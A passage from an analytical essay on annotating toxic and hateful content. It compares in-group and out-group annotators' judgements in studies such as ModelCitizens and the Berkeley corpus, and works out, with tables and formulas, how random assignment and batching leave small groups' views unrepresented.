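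Both of Goyal and colleagues' specialised pools labelled every comment, including those about other groups. *ModelCitizens* instead matches annotators to posts by group membership. Its 828 annotators, all Americans recruited through Prolific, labelled 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each post's toxicity from 1 to 5, and the team counted scores above 3 as toxic.

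The posts are synthetic. The team started with ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and selected 2,520 statements, half of them toxic and half harmless by ToxiGen's scores. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote two short Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one benign. In-group annotators removed implausible conversations, leaving 4,302 versions with context.

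The targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Any two small panels will often disagree, so this figure alone does not show that group membership matters. Suppose that on every post, a quarter of the annotators in each group take the same minority view. Two panels of three deciding by majority would then reach different verdicts on about 26% of posts. Individual annotators in this dataset did disagree a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the targeted group.

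One check is to compare agreement within each group with agreement between the groups. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) does this for emotion labels on posts in African American Vernacular English and other American English, calculating agreement separately for pairs of insiders, pairs of outsiders and mixed pairs. *ModelCitizens* doesn't report this comparison, but it reports missed and amplified harm separately, which helps because chance disagreement should produce about equal amounts of each. The table gives both as percentages of posts.

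| Targeted group | Missed, post alone | Amplified, post alone | Missed, with context | Amplified, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 19.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Black | 6.1 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Jewish | 8.7 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| Latino | 15.2 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| LGBTQ | 13.4 | 21.7 | 10.5 | 29.6 |
| Mexican | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Muslim | 9.3 | 12.3 | 21.2 | 9.9 |
| Women | 4.0 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
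| Average | 10.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |

When annotators saw only the post, amplified harm was more common than missed harm for six of the eight groups. The gap was widest for posts about Black people. With about 315 posts per group, the percentages amount to roughly 89 posts that only outsiders found toxic and 19 that only Black annotators did. For posts about Asians, missed harm was more than three times as common as amplified harm. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, though a few unusually strict or lenient annotators could have contributed to them.

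With context, the two averages were almost equal, and the direction of the difference changed for three groups. Missed harm became more common than amplified harm for posts about Black people and Muslims, and slightly less common for posts about Asians. Amplified harm remained slightly more common on average only because of posts about LGBTQ people. Without them, missed harm would be more common, at about 14.8% compared with 12.8%. *ModelCitizens* correctly describes amplified harm as more common overall, but the evidence is much stronger for isolated statements than for posts in a conversation, which is how people usually see them.

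The totals also depend on how many harmless posts a dataset contains. The paper classes 40% of its posts as toxic, probably based on the in-group's labels, which it treats as correct. If so, outsiders who saw the post alone missed about 27% of the toxic posts and wrongly flagged about 25% of the harmless ones. They amplified more harm than they missed partly because there were more harmless posts to misjudge. With context, they missed about 36% of the toxic posts and still wrongly flagged about 25% of the harmless ones.

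### Moderation tools and the in-group's labels

The team then tested moderation tools and general language models on 669 posts held back for testing. Perspective API matched the in-group's labels on 58.6% of them, OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 68.7%. The best general model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 69.7%. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier. If about 60% of the test posts were harmless, as in the full dataset, a program that labelled every post harmless would have scored about 60%.

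Perspective API came close to being such a program. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic posts a tool catches with the share of its flagged posts that are toxic, was 20.6 out of 100. OpenAI's tool scored 32.2. Both missed most of the posts that the in-group found toxic.

*ModelCitizens* suggests that the tools perform badly because their makers relied too much on out-group labels. That does not fit the errors very well, because the tools mostly missed harm, whereas the out-group annotators in this dataset more often amplified it. A simpler explanation is that the statements rarely contain the open abuse that such tools detect most easily. The team's cut-off of 0.7 for Perspective API would also have made that tool more lenient.

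Training on the new data increased the models' agreement with the in-group. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the in-group on 64.3% of the test posts before this training. The team trained separate copies on different sets of labels, and agreement rose to 72.3% with out-group labels, 74.9% with the majority vote of all six annotators, and 75.2% with in-group labels. The team released the copy trained on in-group labels as LlamaCitizen-8B. A similar model based on Google's Gemma 3 reached 74.7%.

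Most of the improvement therefore came from training on this kind of post, regardless of which group labelled it. Switching from out-group to in-group labels added 2.9 percentage points, or about 19 of the 669 test posts. The model trained on in-group labels also had an advantage because the test used in-group labels. The difference between in-group labels and the majority vote was about two posts, which is too small to be meaningful. But the targeted group was guaranteed half the votes, so this result is not evidence that an ordinary majority vote among randomly assigned annotators would do as well.

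### Why the direction differs from the Berkeley results

These results appear to conflict with those from the Berkeley corpus, in which Sachdeva and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own race. The conflict is greatest for Black annotators, who were relatively sensitive to comments about Black people in the Berkeley data. In *ModelCitizens*, outsiders were far more likely than Black annotators to call isolated posts about Black people toxic. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

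The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. The Berkeley team asked whether a comment contained hate speech, while *ModelCitizens* asked how toxic, offensive or harmful it was *to* the named community. To answer the latter, an outsider has to guess how other people would react, and may rate the comment as more harmful to be cautious. However, Goyal and colleagues used a general definition of toxicity, and their control pool still gave the harsher ratings in most large disagreements. Wording also cannot explain why the direction changed when *ModelCitizens* added context, because the annotators were still judging harm to the same community.

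Readers might also react unusually to machine-written posts. A blunt, unattributed sentence about a minority gives them few clues about who is speaking or why, and outsiders may assume the worst. However, Goyal and colleagues found amplified harm in real news comments, so synthetic text is not its only cause. Machine authorship could still have affected the size of the differences in *ModelCitizens*, which contains no human-written posts for comparison.

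The studies also cover different groups. Sachdeva and colleagues' most detailed results are about race, while *ModelCitizens* includes women, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ people. The paper suggests that Americans have become especially alert to harm against some of these groups. Giorgi and colleagues found that even in the Berkeley corpus, members of some groups saw less hate than outsiders did. So the choice of groups probably explains part of the conflict, but not the results for Black annotators, who appear in both studies.

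Outsiders' stereotypes do not neatly explain the pattern either. Among the isolated posts, outsiders missed the most harm in those about Asians. American stereotypes tend to portray Asians as competent, so the link that Davani and colleagues found between perceived competence and hate labels suggests that outsiders would notice harm in these posts.

The studies also differ in what they measured. Sachdeva and colleagues measured sensitivity relative to each annotator's own habits, while *ModelCitizens* compares the labels themselves. Both findings can be true of the same people. Suppose that outsiders call 40% of comments about Black people toxic, and also 40% of comments about white people, while Black annotators call 35% of comments about Black people toxic and 20% of comments about white people. The Black annotators are *relatively* sensitive to comments about Black people, as in the Berkeley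 results, but outsiders still label more of those comments toxic, as in *ModelCitizens*. The labels matter more for building a filter, because the model learns from them and not from how they compare with each annotator's usual standards.

This may resolve much of the conflict over Black annotators, but the published results cannot confirm it. Goyal and colleagues' public data could be used to test it, because all three pools labelled both comments about African Americans and comments that mentioned neither group. If Black annotators are lenient in general but relatively sensitive to comments about their own group, the African American pool's ratings should be milder than the control pool's on comments that mention neither group, and less so, or not at all, on comments about African Americans. Testing the effect of wording would take a new experiment in which a random half of the annotators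 answered the Berkeley question and the other half answered the *ModelCitizens* question about the same posts.

The make-up of the panels is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Berkeley annotators came from Mechanical Turk, and the *ModelCitizens* annotators came from Prolific some years later. In *ModelCitizens*, 97% of the Black in-group annotators were Christian and 90% of the Jewish ones were male, but the paper gives no similar breakdown for the out-group. Religion was also linked to sensitivity in the Berkeley data, so an apparent difference between Black annotators and outsiders could be partly due to how religious they were. Members of a group also disagree among themselves, about reclaimed slurs for example, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticises comparisons between in-group and out-group for obscuring these disagreements.

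### Errors in both directions

A team without in-group annotators could compensate by lowering the score at which its filter flags a post if outsiders always saw too little harm, or by raising it if they always saw too much. But when outsiders miss harm in some posts and overstate it in others, either change reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The team then needs labels from the targeted group to find out which posts have which error.

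Two of the examples in *ModelCitizens* concern Muslims and head coverings. One post tells women not to wear a hijab because it is a symbol of oppression and not their own choice. Muslim annotators labelled it toxic and outsiders did not, so a filter trained on the outsiders' labels would learn to let such posts through. In the other, someone in a conversation about cultural clothing mentions a man who arrived in America wearing a Muslim head scarf and a woman who asked him to take it off. Outsiders labelled this toxic and Muslim annotators did not, so the same filter could also remove people's accounts of the prejudice they had faced.

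## How much group membership explains

In *ModelCitizens*, three Muslim annotators decide the Muslim verdict on a post about head coverings. Three other Muslims might have labelled it differently, because people who share a religion, race or sexuality still disagree about many things, including what insults them. This disagreement is the most serious objection to choosing annotators by group. If members of a group disagree with one another almost as often as with outsiders, a few of them cannot represent the rest, and a project that pays extra to recruit them may gain little. The objection is largely right about the disagreement, but that does not make outsiders' labels an adequate substitute.

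### Group averages and individual annotators

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The usual reference is a 1950 paper by Robinson. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to labelling. White annotators may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but we cannot infer from this how any particular white annotator will label it.

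Suppose 100 Muslims and 100 non-Muslims judge the airport joke, and 60 of the Muslims and 40 of the non-Muslims call it toxic. This 20-percentage-point gap is large by the standards of this research. But someone who guessed each annotator's label from their religion would be wrong 40% of the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin. Two Muslims picked at random would disagree about 48% of the time, and a Muslim and a non-Muslim about 52%.

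Religion also accounts for very little of the variance in these labels. If "toxic" counts as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1², or 0.01, which is 4% of the total. But religion could still decide the label, because in a majority vote within each group, the Muslims would label the joke toxic and the non-Muslims would not.

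Associations in real data are often about this weak. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. V was 0.17 between annotators' political ideology and their hate speech labels, and it would be 0.20 in the example of the joke.

### Disagreement over reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of agreement within a group. These are words that outsiders have used to demean a group and that some of its members now use among themselves with affection or pride. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Christina Chance and colleagues studied the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word. They collected about 12,000 posts from the social network X, added examples from older datasets, and picked 100 texts for each slur. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators then judged, among other things,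 whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These figures seem to be averages over seven questions, some of which asked for fine distinctions, such as which kind of reclamation a text showed. Annotators agreed somewhat more on whether the slur was derogatory, with alphas of 0.27, 0.19 and 0.33. When they judged whether they would report the text if an outsider had written it, alpha was about 0.25 for the f-word and the b-word but −0.06 for the n-word. The negative value may reflect disagreement, but alpha can also be this low when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

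Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post said that some women "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. A few texts used the f-word in the British sense of a cigarette, and at least one used the b-word for a dog.

In interviews, seven of the annotators linked other disagreements to their own experiences. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought mainly cisgender gay men had reclaimed it. The study counted this person as an insider, but they saw themselves as partly an outsider to the word. The two people interviewed about the b-word had grown up hearing it mostly as misogynistic abuse and came across its friendlier uses later, at college or on social media.

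The sample was small, with only 21 people completing the task and between six and nine of them labelling each slur. It was also unusual, because the team recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in AI. With six annotators, each person belongs to a third of all the pairs compared, so one person who labels very differently from the rest can lower alpha a lot. The team says it did not seek a representative sample, and it does not claim that its results generalise.

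Mixed pools of annotators also produce alphas this low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a chatbot safety dataset. On more ordinary material, members of a group can agree quite well, as the Black annotators in the Berkeley corpus did (0.65). The slur study included no annotators from outside the group, so it cannot show whether outsiders would have agreed more, or whether they would have agreed on the wrong reading. For datasets that include both group members and outsiders, *GRASP* (2023) combines agreement within and across groups in a single index and tests it against random regroupings of the same annotators.

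### Predicting individual labels

If group membership strongly shaped individual labels, a model given each annotator's group should predict those labels better than one without it. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, who each labelled about 22 comments. Their basic model processes every comment with one shared component and has a separate output layer fitted to each annotator's labelling. They then added layers shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built a third model with the same extra layers but with the annotators shuffled among the groups.

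Adding layers for the real groups made no significant difference. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with layers for the real groups and 62.4 with layers for shuffled groups.

This is a demanding test, because the basic model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so group information could add little. The comments were also a general mixture, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to be more useful when the texts are about the groups in question.

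Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) removed the first of these limitations in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings from five datasets, giving some versions the annotator's age, gender, race and education and others an ID number. Demographics improved predictions a little, and IDs improved them much more. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics made almost no difference. The earlier gain came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the profile had helped because it identified individuals.

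That is good evidence against guessing a stranger's ratings from four demographic facts, but weaker evidence about group-specific harm. Three of the five datasets concerned politeness, intimacy and sentiment, and Xu and Jurgens conclude from their survey that identity matters less on tasks with less social content. The 2025 paper also notes a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics helped and IDs did not. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a model of how the annotator's group, the target's group and the content interact, and reports better toxicity detection.

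Sexism datasets come closer to testing whether annotators from the targeted group label differently, because most sexist posts are about women. The results do not always show greater sensitivity within that group. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), a difference between men and women disappeared after a statistical correction. Annotators differed more by attitude than by gender, and those who scored higher on scales of social dominance and neosexism labelled fewer items sexist. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of gender after allowing for differences among tweets and among annotators, and most of the variation came from the tweets. However, these are overall effects, in which missed and amplified harm can cancel out.

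### Wording and annotator traits

Maurer and colleagues analysed four English datasets of harmful language, using up to 19 annotator characteristics and more than 300 linguistic features of the texts, such as the number of slurs in a comment. With so many variables, some will look important by chance. The researchers therefore used a regression built on the assumption that most effects are close to zero, which pulls weak or uncertain estimates towards zero. An effect "survived" if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

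In POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments, five of the seven surviving effects were linguistic, as were 11 of 15 in the Berkeley corpus. No annotator characteristic survived by itself in either dataset, but ideology and age mattered in combination in the Berkeley corpus. Older annotators gave lower hate ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. An analysis of age alone would have averaged these opposite patterns.

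The other two datasets do not show this result. In D3CODE, which has annotators from many countries, the only characteristic to survive in both halves of the pool was how much annotators cared about protecting the vulnerable, and no linguistic feature survived. In the fourth dataset, which Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023, the characteristics that consistently survived were whether annotators minded seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Both questions are so close to the toxicity rating that one would expect them to predict it.

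Even where linguistic features remained predictive and annotator traits did not, I don't think we can infer much from this about who should label which items. Almost everybody gives high ratings to a comment full of slurs. In the earlier equation, such features help explain b, how bad an item seems to people in general, whereas group-specific harm is in c, one person's reaction to one item.

Maurer and colleagues also reran an older analysis of POPQUORN that had found differences by race and age. When they gave each annotator an individual baseline, the demographic effects were no longer statistically significant, although the estimates hardly changed. On a five-point scale, Black annotators' ratings were 0.183 points above those of the comparison group before the change and 0.187 points above afterwards. The standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160 because the new analysis accounted for the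 fact that the 13,036 labels came from only 262 people. The data are compatible with both no difference and a difference of half a point.

None of the four analyses included a variable for whether the annotator belonged to the group that the item targeted. Without one, a real effect can easily be missed. Suppose that Black annotators rate comments about Black people half a point higher than others do, and rate everything else the same. If one comment in ten is about Black people, the overall difference is 0.05 points, which this kind of regression would probably shrink to zero. So the results do not contradict those of Sachdeva and colleagues, who tested whether annotators belonged to the targeted group in the Berkeley corpus and found modest effects for some groups.

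The closest thing to such a test was in D3CODE, where women seemed to give higher ratings to items with slurs related to prostitution. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women of different backgrounds label items with slurs aimed at women. Their own results show why the number of women matters. When they split D3CODE's 4,309 annotators at random into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. Some of that mismatch must come from effects falling just short of the cut-off, but demographically similar pools can clearly label differently.

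### Attributing polarisation to groups

Agreement scores like alpha do not distinguish between annotators who are spread out around one opinion and annotators who are split into two camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, measure the split directly from the histogram of an item's ratings. A histogram with a single peak scores 0, even if it is wide, and a histogram with half the ratings at the lowest value and half at the highest scores 1.

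To see whether a group helps to explain the split, the method takes the items that are polarised to begin with and calculates the polarisation among that group's members alone, P_group. It then draws random sets of annotators of the same size and calculates their average polarisation, P_random. If a comment divides men from women, the women alone should be less polarised than a random set containing both. The published index is:

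apunim = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random)

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied the index to four datasets and found that race or ethnicity was the strongest contributor in the three on hate speech. In one of these, the index was −0.30 for Black annotators and 0.14 for white annotators. Most of the other significant values were between −0.1 and 0.1. A value of 0.14 does not mean that white annotators account for 14% of the polarisation, and the paper gives no such percentage for any group. It reports that most items have some polarisation that no way of grouping the annotators can explain, perhaps because of the instructions or chance.

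The direction of the results is unclear because the paper's formula contradicts its explanation. According to the explanation, a positive value means that a group's members are less polarised among themselves than a random set would be. But when the group is less polarised, with P_group at 0.2 and P_random at 0.5, the formula gives −0.6. Either the formula or the explanation must be the wrong way round, and several of the paper's conclusions depend on which. For example, the paper reports that very religious annotators agree with one another and disagree with everyone else, but if the sign is reversed, they disagree among themselves.

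The method also needs many labels per item. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their estimates became stable at around 20 annotators, but two of their datasets had only five or six per item. Averaging over thousands of items helps with the overall figures, but the method still cannot be used on a single comment with three labels, where most projects would not get even two annotators from the same group.

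### Why outsiders are not a substitute

Good evidence supports the objection. Members of a group disagree, sometimes nearly as much as people in general, and demographic traits poorly predict what an individual will say. A project that collects one label from a Muslim annotator and records it as "the Muslim view" commits the ecological fallacy.

However, the remedy for a small sample is a larger sample of the same people. In the earlier example, 60% of Muslims and 40% of non-Muslims find the joke toxic. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel from each group would label it toxic by majority vote.

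| Annotators on the panel | All Muslim | All non-Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

A panel of three Muslims is wrong about what most Muslims find toxic about a third of the time. With 25 Muslims, the error rate falls to 15%. Adding non-Muslims raises the error rate, because a larger panel of non-Muslims gives a better estimate of what non-Muslims find toxic.

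It takes about 92 Muslim annotators to estimate the share of Muslims who find the joke toxic, with a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. At the 17 cents a label that Rahman and colleagues paid, that costs about $16 for one item, or $160,000 for ten thousand, before any extra cost of finding the annotators.

This reply holds only if the two groups label differently. If 60% of non-Muslims also found the joke toxic, their labels would serve just as well and cost less. But a project needs labels from both groups to learn where they differ, as with the missed and amplified harm in *ModelCitizens*.

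Sometimes more labels will show only that the group is evenly split, as it may well be on many reclaimed slurs. That is still useful to know, because either label would misrepresent half the group. Chance and colleagues argue that in-group annotation is insufficient for reclaimed language, but also call in-group perspectives necessary for understanding harm.

Extra in-group annotators can also help when only some members of the group have the relevant knowledge. One text in the slur study paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname. If one Black annotator in five would recognise the song, a panel of three has about a 49% chance of including someone who would, and a panel of ten about an 89% chance. The others might change their minds if that person could tell them, but most labelling projects give annotators no way to talk to each other.

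Another response would be to select annotators by attitude rather than identity, since attitude predicted sexism labels better than gender did, but this comes close to choosing the answers in advance. A team that recruited only people with low neosexism scores would get more "sexist" labels than a team that recruited only people with high scores, and neither could use its labels as independent evidence of what is sexist.

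Matching items to narrower groups of annotators is more defensible. The trans interviewee's view of the f-word suggests that "LGBTQIA+" is too broad a category for that slur, and a project could look specifically for gay men or trans people. But narrower groups have fewer members in the pool, so the item is less likely to reach any of them.

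## What random assignment does to a small group's judgements

When a group is small and each item gets only a few labels, random assignment is unlikely to send an item to anyone in the group. A short formula gives the probability.

### The chance of reaching anyone in the group

Let p be the group's share of the annotator pool. One randomly chosen annotator is an outsider with probability 1 − p. If an item's k annotators are independent draws, the probability that all of them are outsiders is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one in-group annotator labels the item, so:

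P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Independence is a fair assumption for a large pool. Nobody gets the same item twice, so each outsider drawn makes an insider slightly more likely on the next draw, but the effect is small even in a small pool. With 30 annotators, four of them from the group, the true chance of drawing at least one insider at k = 3 is 36.0%, and the formula gives 34.9%. More importantly, p has to be the group's share of the labelling, which can differ from its share of the annotators when a minority of them do much of the work, as in *Hotter and Colder*.

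The table applies the formula to a pool that matches the US population. It uses the shares Goyal and colleagues quote, 13.4% for African Americans and 4.5% for LGBTQ people.

| Labels per item (k) | At least one African American annotator | At least one LGBTQ annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 76.3% | 36.9% |
| 21 | 95.1% | 62.0% |
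| 66 | over 99.9% | 95.2% |

When three annotators are randomly assigned to each item, about two-thirds of items have no African American annotator. African Americans still supply 13.4% of the labels across the whole dataset, which matches their share of the population. A panel of three can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% African American, so that average combines many items with no labels from African Americans and some on which they supply a third or more.

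A group can also be present on a panel without being able to decide the label. African Americans provide at least two of the three labels on 4.9% of items. Going from three labels to five raises the chance that at least one African American is on the panel from 35% to 51%, but lowers the chance that they are in the majority from 4.9% to 1.9%. This is because a larger panel tends to resemble the population more closely, and African Americans make up far less than half of the population.

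An item has a 95% chance of getting at least one in-group annotator when (1 − p)^k = 0.05, where k is the number of labels per item and p is the group's share of annotators. Solving for k gives about 3/p, or 21 labels for African Americans and 66 for LGBTQ people. At the 17 cents a label that Rahman and colleagues paid, labelling ten thousand items would cost about $36,000 with 21 labels each and $112,000 with 66, compared with $5,100 for three. With 21 or 66 labels, the average item gets about three from the group in question. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found in *NUTMEG* that much larger groups can also get too few labels, using a simulation with a 20% minority and five labels per item.

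### The shares in real pools

A real pool's demographics may not match the country's. The Berkeley annotators came from Mechanical Turk, which is no longer much of a guide to the present because Amazon set 30 September 2026 as its closing date (TechRadar, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*). Prolific is a better guide. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from about 12,900 Americans on Prolific, 14.2% of whom were Black. At that share, the chance of at least one Black annotator is 37% at k = 3 and 54% at k = 5, almost the same as in the first table.

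Smaller groups fare much worse. The next table adds two religious groups from the survey sample in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI alignment methods.

| Group | Sample | Share | Chance at k = 3 | Chance at k = 5 | Labels for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Cheng and colleagues | 14.2% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 20 |
| Hispanic | Cheng and colleagues | 7.4% | 20.6% | 31.9% | 39 |
| Muslim | *Position* | 2% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 149 |
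| Jewish | *Position* | 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 299 |
| Native American | Cheng and colleagues | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 498 |

If Muslims make up 2% of the pool, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of the three people who receive the airport joke is Muslim. The chance falls to about 2% in the Berkeley pool, where Giorgi and colleagues report 56 Muslims, about 0.7% of the annotators.

These shares vary a good deal between projects. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), a survey of 83 people on Prolific, 19% of participants were Black, compared with 8% in *Position*. With three labels per item, the chance that at least one annotator is Black is 47% at the first share and 22% at the second. A team that wants to use the formula should therefore count its own annotators rather than rely on census figures.

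Buying a "representative sample" doesn't solve the problem, because Prolific matches these samples to the national population on age, sex and either ethnicity or political affiliation, according to its help page, but not on religion or sexual orientation. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compared a Prolific sample with one from the polling company Ipsos and found that 36% of the Prolific participants were non-religious, compared with 22% of the Ipsos participants. Religious minorities may well be scarcer on Prolific than in the country.

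The help page also gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.2% of the population. Its proportional share of a sample of 300 is 0.6 of a participant, so Prolific's algorithm rounds up and includes at least one. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this minimum. An item with three labels is in effect a sample of three people. African Americans' proportional share of that sample is 0.4 of a person, and about two times in three it includes none. Maurer and colleagues warn that many of a dataset's items will therefore have labels only from people in majority groups.

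### What the group's own members see

If a share t of the items target a group and each annotator labels n randomly assigned items, a member of that group has a (1 − t)^n chance of seeing none of the items that target it. For example, if 2% of items target Muslims and everyone labels 20 items, a Muslim annotator has a 67% chance of seeing none that target Muslims.

For a whole dataset, it is more useful to count the labels that in-group annotators give to items about their own group. A dataset of N items contains N × t items about the group. Each gets k labels, and each label has probability p of coming from a member. The expected number is therefore:

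E = N × t × k × p

Suppose a project randomly assigns three annotators to each of 10,000 items, and that 2% of the items are about Muslims and 2% of the annotators are Muslim. The expected number of labels from Muslim annotators on items about Muslims is 10,000 × 0.02 × 3 × 0.02 = 12. Those labels will fall on about 12 different items, so about 188 of the 200 items about Muslims will have no label from a Muslim annotator.

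If each annotator labels 20 items, the pool has 1,500 people, including 30 Muslims. The team can truthfully report that 30 Muslims took part, but only about ten of them will have judged any item about Muslims. Together the 30 supply 600 labels, of which 12 are on items about Muslims. At 17 cents a label, the whole project costs $5,100, or $425 for each of those 12 labels. Random assignment is therefore a very expensive way to learn what Muslims think of the airport joke, although the project does need the other labels for its other items.

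A small group has a low p, and if few of the collected items are about it, t is low as well. Because p and t are multiplied, a group with half another group's share of both the pool and the items gets a quarter as many labels.

### Batches

Projects usually group items into batches and give each batch to a few people. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected five ratings on each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated the comments in batches of 20, and the same five people rated every comment in a batch. Orlikowski and colleagues used toxicity labels from this dataset in 2023.

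About 16% of Kumar and colleagues' participants identified as LGBTQ+. Each batch of 20 comments had five annotators, so under random assignment the chance that none of them identified as LGBTQ+ is 0.84^5, or 42%. That would leave about 2,250 of the dataset's 5,381 batches, or some 45,000 comments, without an LGBTQ+ annotator.

Batching does not change that expected total. If the team had drawn five new people for every comment, about 45,000 comments would still have lacked an LGBTQ+ annotator, but they would have been scattered across the sets. The chance that all 20 comments in a given set lacked one would have been 0.42 to the power of 20, or about one in 37 million.

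Clustered gaps are more harmful when the items in a batch resemble each other. Suppose a team fills its batches in the order it collected the comments, and one batch contains most of a long argument about a new mosque. The three people who label that batch may all be non-Muslims. Shuffling the comments first would spread the argument over many batches at no extra cost.

Batches also make a dataset's coverage less predictable. For 1,000 items with three labels each and a group that makes up 13.4% of the pool, the expected share of items with no in-group label is 65%. If the project draws annotators separately for every item, the actual share will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of that. If it uses batches of 20, the typical deviation is nearly 7 points, because the project makes only 50 draws instead of 1,000.

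When a batch includes anyone from the group, it often includes only one person, whose habits then affect all 20 items. This matters more when one person's labels are more strongly correlated after accounting for differences between items. If that correlation is 0.2, for example, 20 labels from one person are only about as useful for estimating the group's average as four labels from different people. The same problem caused the larger standard error in Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of POPQUORN.

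Anyone checking a published dataset for such gaps has to work out which items were in the same batch. None of the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues studied records this. Maurer and colleagues reconstructed the batches in Kumar and colleagues' data by looking for items that had the same set of annotator IDs.

### Averages over a dataset and differences on one item

Random assignment can still measure how a group's judgements differ from other people's *on average*. Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a randomly chosen comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, after allowing for other recorded traits and experiences. They could estimate this well because they had more than 2,700 LGBTQ+ participants, even though about 45,000 of the comments probably had no LGBTQ+ rater.

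The standard error of a difference between two averages shows why both can be true. It measures how far an estimated difference would typically stray from the true one by chance. For n₁ in-group labels and n₀ out-group labels, it is:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the labels within each group. For yes-or-no labels, a group's variance is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. In the earlier example, 60% of Muslims and 40% of non-Muslims find the airport joke toxic, so both variances are 0.24 and the true gap is 20 percentage points. The table shows how well different panels could measure that gap.

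| Muslim labels | Non-Muslim labels | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | No estimate possible |
| 1 | 2 | 60 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 49 points |
| 5 | 5 | 31 points |
| 100 | 100 | 7 points |

With no labels from Muslims, there is nothing to compare, and the formula divides by zero. With one label from a Muslim and two from others, the standard error is three times the gap. Even that figure assumes that the variance among Muslims is already known, and it can't be estimated from one person.

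Even a thousand non-Muslim labels reduce the standard error only from 60 points to 49, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the single Muslim label. The row with five labels from each side corresponds to the design that Goyal and colleagues used. This design ensures that members of the group label every comment, but it still cannot measure a 20-point gap on any single comment.

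Pooling the labels from all 200 items about Muslims in the ten-thousand-item dataset gives 12 labels from Muslim annotators and 588 from others. If the same 60–40 split holds across them, the standard error is 14 points, which is still too large to establish a 20-point gap. With ten times as many items, the team would have 120 labels from Muslim annotators on 2,000 items about Muslims, and the standard error would fall to 4.5 points. That is enough to establish the average gap, but about 1,880 of the items would still have no label from a Muslim annotator. Adding items makes the estimate of the average gap more precise but doesn't change the chance that a given item gets a label from a Muslim annotator, which depends only on k and p.

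Knowing the average gap does not fix the individual labels either. Adding a correction, such as the group-level term in Sachdeva and colleagues' model, to the score of every item about Muslims would shift all those scores by the same amount. The items would stay in the same order, so the correction could not identify the ones whose harm outsiders had missed.

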